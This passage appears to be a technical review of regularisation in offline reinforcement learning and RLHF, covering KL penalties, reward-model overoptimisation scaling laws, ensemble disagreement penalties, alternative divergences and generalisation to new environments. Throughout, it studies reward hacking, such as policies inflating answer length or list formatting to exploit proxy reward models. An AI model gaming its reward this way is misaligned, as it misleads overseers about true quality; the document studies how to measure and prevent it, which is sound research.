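Developers of language models also have to decide how far a policy may move from known behaviour when a learned model scores its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The objective subtracts α times the language model's KL divergence from the starting model to keep the two close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common version that penalises each token by α times the change in its log-probability and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. According to a revised version of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence was still the most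 popular regulariser in 2026.

Most parts of RLHF have a counterpart in offline reinforcement learning.

| Offline reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Behaviour policy | Starting model |
| Recorded rewards | Human comparisons |
| Critic | Reward model |
| Regularisation strength α | Weight on the KL divergence |

The formula for the KL-regularised policy also applies to RLHF, with the starting model as the reference. But an RLHF episode is often a single decision. For example, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the only state and the whole response as the only action. This setup has no Bellman target, so an overestimate can't spread to earlier states.

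The language model can also generate new responses during training, and the reward model scores them immediately. These scores can be as unreliable as a critic's estimates for unsupported actions, because no person has judged the new responses. However, developers can sometimes collect labels for these responses, whereas an offline agent can't collect new data.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the two settings fundamentally different because offline reinforcement learning suffers from poor coverage, whereas their work addresses a misspecified reward. A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons can have both problems.

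### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward, but human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

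They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n;
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd, and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended the test to 60,000.

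Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell less. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered little, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward by itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the true reward keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after extra length stops improving quality.

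In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they caution that this result may depend on other training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a KL limit reduces the set of allowed policies but leaves the faulty reward unchanged.

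The same kind of curve appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

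### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the KL limit to the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no policy can improve the average reward by more than

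σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data term comes from the expected maximum of many Gaussian variables. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. Once the limit K exceeds roughly log(pM), loosening it further can't raise the bound, but it lets the policy exploit the proxy more.

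A hundredfold increase in data therefore justifies raising the KL limit by log 100, or about 4.6. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about 8 to 12.6 and the largest possible gain by about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This is a good fit given that the theory assumes a comparison provides no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise. The law is most useful for deciding how the limit should grow with the dataset, because p is hard to know. It gives one limit for all prompts and can't identify which prompts have too few comparisons.

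### Penalising disagreement among reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the initial weights of their output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean;
- the minimum;
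- the mean minus λ times the variance.

They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

Best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 showed no overoptimisation when the ensemble's rewards were combined by taking their minimum or by penalising their variance. Taking their mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. For proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

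Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. They repeated this for three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and three tasks. The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but disagreed more as training moved the policy further from its starting point. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run.

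For best-of-n sampling with the largest proxies, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

These ensembles average the scores, so the improvement doesn't come from penalising disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference overall, although it helped slightly with smaller reward models on summarisation. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, and a penalty helps further only where members disagree more about responses whose average score is still too high.

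Members of an ensemble also shared errors. When the ensemble rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every member favoured these changes, so disagreement among them gave little warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. The critics in offline reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

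Their evaluation may understate the problem because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. A separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons detected more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning.

The ensemble members also need a common zero point for their disagreement to be meaningful. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so two reward models, like two critics, can differ by a constant and still imply the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) also centres the scores, and keeps each member near its random initial weights to preserve diversity.

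### How large should the uncertainty penalty be?

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Variance grows with the square of that scale, so multiplying every score by ten means dividing λ by ten.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ by treating the reward as uncertain and letting an imaginary adversary shift its distribution downwards. The adversary pays a price of α per unit of KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

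−α log E[exp(−r/α)],

where the average runs over the ensemble or another estimate of the reward's distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2α),

which is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty with λ = 1/(2α). The general formula approaches the mean as α grows and the minimum as α approaches zero. Weakening the KL penalty therefore strengthens the penalty for disagreement.

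The Gaussian version can be far too pessimistic when α is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At α = 0.2, the general formula gives −1.7, but the Gaussian one gives −5.2, well below the lowest score.

This derivation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the adversary's penalty has the same weight as the KL term. Hahami and colleagues assume this for simplicity and say that the two weights need not match. The second is that an adversary exists, which makes the result cautious. Their alternative derivation, which treats a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal, gives μ + σ²/(2α) and so favours uncertain responses.

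The paper tests neither formula on a language model. Its value for λ works only if the ensemble's variance is well calibrated, and with five members, the variance estimate alone has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may work in practice because it compensates for poor calibration.

Full ensembles also take a lot of memory, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with a penalty related to

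√(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where h is the reward model's feature vector for a response and Σ is the covariance of the features of responses from the starting model. This has the same form as the standard error in the linear case. It can be large for an unusual response even when every member of an ensemble would agree, provided that the features register what is unusual about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also targets atypical responses, subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each score in best-of-n sampling.

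*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

These penalties change the reward, but a few methods vary the KL strength itself, which is closer to setting α for each state. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, which outperformed a uniform penalty on addition problems. This certainty doesn't account for overconfidence, a limitation noted in the paper. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the KL strength according to epistemic uncertainty, but does so to encourage exploration, aiming to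 recover correct tokens to which the starting model gives too little probability. Uncertainty can therefore justify loosening the constraint when training provides reliable evidence about what is correct.

### Regularisers other than KL divergence

KL divergence can stay small while a policy greatly increases the probability of rare responses. The χ² divergence is more sensitive to this. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the starting model π₀, where π is the new policy's probability for a response. If the reward model's error is e, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

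average of |e| under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(average of e² under π₀).

So χ² limits how much larger the reward model's errors can become for the new policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives this as the main reason to prefer χ² to KL divergence.

Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and the new policy produces it 10% of the time. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.6, but its χ² divergence is about 100. Suppose also that the reward model overrates these responses by 10 and makes no other errors. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.1 under the starting model, but it overrates the new policy's responses by 1 on average.

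Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, which matters when episodes have many steps. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but ending up with a lower true reward than under that base policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires less regularisation. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, χ² was often better than KL and less sensitive to regularisation strength.

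KL penalties fail more severely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the starting model, without becoming any more useful. For example, suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x² under the starting model. A policy that gives 1% probability to the most overrated 1 in 100 million responses has a KL divergence of about 0.13, but its average score rises by at least 100. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same change would raise the score by only about 0.06. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails.

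Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one on the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. They reason that a small change in a response should seldom change its quality much, so a sharp peak suggests an error. The method beat a KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics tasks, including one where a language model judged the answers. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. They also note that the proof doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that always scores longer answers higher could create such a region.

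### *Pessimism's Paradox*

These regularisers are all based on the idea that limiting the policy's departure reduces overoptimisation. In a workshop paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a stronger constraint during offline training can increase reward hacking during later online training.

They trained the language model Qwen3-14B by DPO on a general preference dataset. DPO has its own regularisation strength, which they set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured the true reward as the share of final answers that were correct.

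They measure damage by dividing the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracting the true-reward ratio from the proxy-reward ratio, and adding up the positive differences over training. As strength increased, damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8, and average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

Several problems prevent these results from supporting the claim:

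- **The online penalty also changed.** Its weight was proportional to the offline strength, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two phases.
- **There were only three results, without error bars.** Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 is unjustified.
- **The measure depends on an arbitrary zero point.** If the proxy score rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its ratio to the starting value rises from 1 to 6. Adding 1 to every score would leave the training signal unchanged, but the ratio would then rise only to 1.45.
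- **The gap was mostly negative.** Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the proxy overestimating true performance. By their definition, it means that the proxy's ratio was lower than that of the true reward.

The gap at the lowest strength reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero. There may have been no correct answers at the start. The denominator would then be only the small constant that prevents division by zero, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of this size. The extreme value would then reflect an improvement in true performance. The paper doesn't report the accuracies, so it isn't clear that true performance fell in any of the runs.

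The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong constraint makes responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, into regions where the models disagree. But the policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, was almost the same at all three constraint strengths. In the appendix, they also derive that entropy rises with the strength, which contradicts the proposition the derivation is meant to prove. Responses at the highest strength were also slightly closer to the training data than those at the lowest, with cosine distances of 0.163 and about 0.175 respectively.

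Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that more strengths, models and tasks need testing. A better test would also keep the online penalty fixed, repeat each run with several seeds, and report the accuracies directly. Offline caution may still give little protection once online training begins, because the policy can move away from its cautious starting point. One of their suggestions for future work is to lower the strength when disagreement grows, which would give the policy more freedom where its reward is least certain.

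### Combining a KL limit with an ensemble

A KL penalty depends on how unusual a response is for the starting model, so it can discourage the policy from moving to unfamiliar responses that every reward model overrates. An ensemble penalty can lower the score of a fairly common response that only some of the reward models overrate, because it depends on whether they disagree.

Coste and colleagues found evidence that ensembles and a KL penalty work well together. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with α = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed α = 0.2, and its final gold score was significantly lower. In this setting, using the ensemble to handle some of the reward error allowed a weaker constraint on the policy.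 Eisenstein and colleagues also obtained higher reward at a given KL divergence with ensembles.

Both protections fail when all the reward models share an error that the policy can exploit without moving far from the starting model. List formatting may be such a case. Suppose the starting model uses lists in 8% of its answers, the rate in the human comparisons. Raising this to 50%, with no other change, produces a KL divergence of about 0.61. Choosing the best of four responses produces 0.64, so a KL limit tight enough to prevent the change would also prevent most useful optimisation. The ensemble wouldn't prevent the change either, because all its members would overrate lists.

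New human comparisons can correct such an error if they include the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their fitted reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model after each stage of optimisation. If a and b stay constant and the distances d add up across stages, dividing the same total distance into k stages raises the final gold score by bd log k. At the distance where a single stage would peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction with repeated labelling, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

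## Does disagreement predict performance in new situations?

Once deployed, an offline agent may meet three kinds of situation that its dataset left out:

- an unsupported action in a familiar state, such as an unusual torque in a normal standing pose;
- an unfamiliar state in the same environment, such as a stumble that no recorded robot made;
- a new environment, such as a maze with different walls or a robot with a heavier load.

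A constraint towards the data mainly addresses unsupported actions. The penalty α(π(s) − a)² requires a recorded action a, so training applies it only at recorded states. At other states, the actor network extrapolates from the recorded behaviour if α is large and from actions with high estimated value if α is small, but neither provides evidence about the new state. Setting α from disagreement doesn't change this, because algorithms like TD3+BC stop using α when training ends. Disagreement at a new state can affect the agent's action there only if the agent calculates it during deployment, as in policy switching.

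The critics also extrapolate to state-action pairs that are not in the data. *Reining Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Representation Distinction* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an update at a recorded pair changes the estimate at any other pair by approximately kδ times the learning rate. Here δ is the target minus the current estimate at the recorded pair, and k is the dot product of the two estimates' gradients with respect to the network's weights. The formula applies equally to unsupported actions and unfamiliar states. In very wide networks, k is almost the same for every member of an ensemble. An error in a shared target then shifts all the members' estimates for the same unrecorded pair in the same direction, so they can agree on a wrong value.

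### Unfamiliar states in the same environment

Even a good policy can easily reach unfamiliar states. If each step has a 1% chance of taking the agent outside the states the data cover, about 63% of episodes will do so within 100 steps.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much each of three possible causes contributes to poor performance: inaccurate values, a poor method of extracting a policy from those values, and poor generalisation of the policy to the states that arise in deployment.

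One study compared value learning with policy extraction by training the value function and the policy on different amounts of data, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. Maximising the critic's estimate with a cloning penalty, as TD3+BC does, did at least as well as IQL's weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The regularisation strength also determined which kind of data helped. The table gives scores for a maze task with varying goals.

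| α | 0.1 million records for both | 10 million for the value function, 0.1 million for the policy | 0.1 million for the value function, 10 million for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 56 |
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 49 | 21 |

The policy gained nothing from a better value function when the constraint was strong, and almost nothing from more policy data when the constraint was weak. However, Park and colleagues studied only methods that finish training the values before extracting a policy. The actor's unsupported actions never entered the critic's targets, so we can infer little from the results about how much inaccurate values limit algorithms like TD3+BC.

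Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between a policy's action and an expert's in states from the training data, states from held-out data, and states the policy itself visited. They trained policies offline with IQL on six D4RL tasks, then let them keep learning in the environment. In many of these tasks, the error in visited states fell as returns rose, while the other two errors stayed flat. Park and colleagues conclude that offline algorithms may already learn about as good a policy as they can on familiar states, and that performance often depends mainly on unfamiliar ones.

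The evidence for unfamiliar states is good, but a flat error can still be large. On the task where a robot hand turns a pen, the error was above 1 even at training states. Some of that error may be harmless, since an action can differ from the expert's and work just as well.

Park and colleagues added noise to the actions of the policy that collected the maze data, which made the recorded behaviour worse but covered more states. With 10 million records to train both the value function and the new policy, the score rose from 65 to 97. With 0.1 million, it fell from 54 to 38, although scores at that size varied widely between seeds.

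Their other remedy acts during deployment. It shifts each of the policy's actions a short way in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises,

a ← a + η ∇ₐQ(s, a),

where η sets the size of the step. This improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks. It is close to the opposite of pessimism, because it trusts the critic more in states where the data give least support. An agent could shorten the step when an ensemble's gradients disagree, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

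### New environments

Mazes and video games are convenient for testing agents in new environments because a program can generate any number of levels. Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, built an offline benchmark from Procgen, a set of 16 such games. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same kind of test, training a world model on 200 levels of each game and testing agents on other levels.

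In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023) compared behavioural cloning with five offline algorithms: BCQ, CQL, IQL and two that treat trajectories as sequences. According to Museur's (2024) bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Closing the Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning with WSAC-N*, cloning generalised better to new environments. Better trajectories also helped, but adding data without making it more diverse had a negligible effect.

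*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. If a dataset merges several environments without labelling them, no algorithm can distinguish it from data collected in a single average environment. For each action, this average gives more weight to the environments where the action was taken most often, so an action that people mostly take where it works looks better than it is.

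Their example has two environments with three actions each. The merged data always show a reward of 1 for two of the actions and 0 for the third. But each of the first two was recorded only in the environment where it earns 1, and a policy that chooses between them earns 0 on average over both environments. The third action would earn 0.5. Disagreement in an ensemble would not reveal the problem, because with enough records every critic would learn a value of exactly 1 for the two misleading actions. Cloning would hardly do better, since it would copy the same two actions. The example therefore explains why offline reinforcement learning can fail, but not why cloning beats it.

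Wang and colleagues then apply pessimism to each labelled environment separately and optimise the average. Ignoring constants, the loss of the resulting policy is at most

√(log N / n) + average over environments of Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ],

where n is the number of training environments and N measures how many substantially different policies are available. The second term is the uncertainty bound from pessimistic value iteration. More records from the same environments reduce only that term, while halving the first requires four times as many environments. This fits the finding that larger datasets without more diversity had little effect. Disagreement among critics trained on one environment can at best estimate Γ, so it can be close to zero when n is far too small.

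### Pessimism and symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, question whether the amount of pessimism affects performance in new environments. They studied a simulated two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder was at one of four points on the circle in training and could be anywhere on the circle in testing. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which torques are best, so a policy that learns this symmetry will work from any shoulder position.

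They trained networks to reproduce value estimates that they had deliberately made too low. They lowered some estimates equally in matching states, which preserved the symmetry, and others unequally. The table shows the average test return over 50 seeds, on a scale where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric reductions | Asymmetric reductions |
|---|---|---|
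| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The cleanest comparison is at a reduction of 1, because both kinds of network performed perfectly in training. At a reduction of 10, the asymmetric networks also failed in training. For very wide networks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming generalisation, as long as the best action's value stays far enough above those of the other actions. They also prove that much milder asymmetric pessimism can fail.

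This is a problem for any rule based on disagreement, because disagreement depends on the data's coverage, which is seldom symmetric. If the data contain 10,000 records with the shoulder at one point and 100 at another, the standard error is ten times as large at the second. A rule that set α from this error would keep the policy near the recorded actions at the second point and let it follow the critic at the first, although the same torques are best at both.

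Weltevrede and colleagues enforce the symmetry directly, with a loss that makes the actor give the same output for a state and its rotated copy. They trained IQL on data from only one shoulder position. With poor-quality data, this loss raised the test return from 0.32 to 0.85, while adding rotated copies to the training data instead raised it to 0.61. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and they tested it only on this task.

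### When disagreement equals test error

In supervised learning, disagreement can predict performance on new data surprisingly well. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. They compared how often the two networks labelled new images differently with how often a single network was wrong. Only the error rate requires the correct labels.

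If both networks have an error rate of ε, their disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. In practice it was close to ε. On the CIFAR-10 test set, networks trained from different initial weights on 10,000 images had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two networks disagree equals their test error rate, on average over training runs. An ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs that a fraction q of its networks assign to a given class, a fraction q belong to that class.

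The proof is short for two classes, A and B. Take all the inputs that a fraction q of the networks label A. Two randomly chosen networks disagree about such an input with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

By calibration, a fraction q of these inputs are A, and a random network mislabels them with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are B, and a random network mislabels them with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). This equality holds for every q, so it holds over the whole distribution.

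Without calibration, the disagreement rate can be far from the error rate. If 80% of networks label a group of inputs A, the disagreement rate is 32%, whatever the true labels are. If only 60% of the group really are A, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

The theorem still holds when the new data differ from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training on one style and testing on another. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately for all but three of the 12 combinations. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

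Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Assuming that calibration carries over is risky, because they found that ensembles were less calibrated the more their members disagreed, even on data like the training set. The estimate is therefore least reliable when it predicts high error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled test data unless calibration is known in advance.

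### Why the theorem does not cover critics

A classifier's error can be measured on held-out examples once their correct labels are collected. A critic's held-out records contain a reward and a next state but not the action's true value, so we can measure the critic's Bellman error but not its error in value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 50 has a Bellman error of only 50 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.5.

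Values are also numbers, not classes, so the calibration condition has to change. The closest equivalent is that the expected squared difference between two critics' estimates equals the expected squared error of one critic. In the earlier example, where the critics have a shared error of 2 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared difference is 2 and the expected squared error is 5. The two would be equal only if the shared error were the same size as the standard deviation of the independent errors.

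The theorem also averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, so it doesn't cover actions that an actor selects for their high estimates.

The theorem fits behavioural cloning with discrete actions better, because the demonstrator's action is then a label. If an ensemble of cloned policies is calibrated in a new maze, its members disagree with each other as often as they fail, on average, to match a demonstrator there. But a wrong turn may add one step or make the whole episode fail, so even the rate of mismatches does not predict the return.

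### WSAC-N on unseen mazes

Museur tested ensemble pessimism on new tasks directly. WSAC-N is SAC-N with an additional weight on each record in the critics' loss,

w = 0.5 + 1/(1 + exp(T × sd)),

where sd is the critics' standard deviation at the next state and action, and T is a positive constant. The weight is 1 when the critics agree and approaches 0.5 as they disagree more. Records with uncertain targets therefore count for less, in addition to SAC-N's usual penalty from taking the minimum.

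The agent had to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. It trained on 40 starting situations and faced 40 new ones in each of two tests. One test kept the training layouts and goals but changed the agent's starting position and direction. The other also changed the layout. Museur expected WSAC-N to match cloning on expert data and beat it on suboptimal data, but cloning did better with both kinds of data, and the results were similar in the two tests.

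The thesis leaves open whether disagreement was to blame. It does not compare WSAC-N with SAC-N or with a version without an ensemble, and it reports returns without checking whether disagreement was higher on the tasks the agent failed. Museur also kept adding seeds until the 95% confidence intervals stopped overlapping, which makes a chance difference more likely to appear significant. Museur tried the same number of setting combinations for WSAC-N and cloning, although WSAC-N had more settings to tune.

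In Ghosh and colleagues' maze experiment, a policy with no ensemble solved about as many new mazes as the one based on a lower confidence bound.

### Can disagreement warn of failure?

Disagreement measured on the dataset alone can't give much warning of failure outside it, because it is computed at the recorded states and actions. It is the same whether a robot later walks on carpet or on ice. Measuring disagreement at the states the agent meets during deployment is more informative and requires no rewards.

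Disagreement among the critics can reflect only what is in their input. If a robot carries a heavier load but its state contains only joint angles and velocities, the same state and action produce the same disagreement as before, even if the robot is about to fall. With images, the opposite error is possible, since a new background colour may make the critics disagree although the task has not changed. Disagreement is therefore most useful as a warning when the state shows dangerous changes but not harmless ones.

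A dataset with labelled environments allows a partial test of whether disagreement predicts performance in new situations, without running any new policy. One could withhold ten environments, train critics on the rest to predict the behaviour policy's return, and compare their predictions with the returns recorded in the withheld environments. The recorded returns are noisy, but they are real outcomes, so the comparison would show whether the critics disagree more where their predictions are worse. With only ten environments, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The test would cover only the behaviour policy's actions, so a policy that departs from them could still fail in an environment where the critics predicted the recorded returns well.
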